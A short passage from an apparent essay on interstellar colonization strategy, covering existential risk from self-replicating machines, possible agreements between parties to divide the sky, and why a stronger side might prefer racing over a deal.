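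Other writers want to delay interstellar travel for safety. If a single colony could start a disaster that destroyed the galaxy, for instance with self-replicating machines, every new independent colony would add to the danger. With 10 billion colonies, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, the galaxy would last about a century on average. Nobody knows whether such disasters are possible, but if they are, even Locusts would have a reason to accept a limit.

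An agreement to divide the sky might not have to last very long. Hanson and Sandberg both expect a settled system to be easy to defend, so each party might be secure once its first probes had arrived throughout its part. Until then, the agreement would depend on everyone being able to see who was launching what, and in which direction.

The stronger party may not want a deal. By Sandberg's reasoning, the side with the most resources wins an open race between mature technologies unless its rival surprises it, and the race wastes very little. By signing, that side would give up a large part of the universe to save the tiny fraction that racing would waste. It has more reason to sign early, before it knows whether it will be the stronger side.
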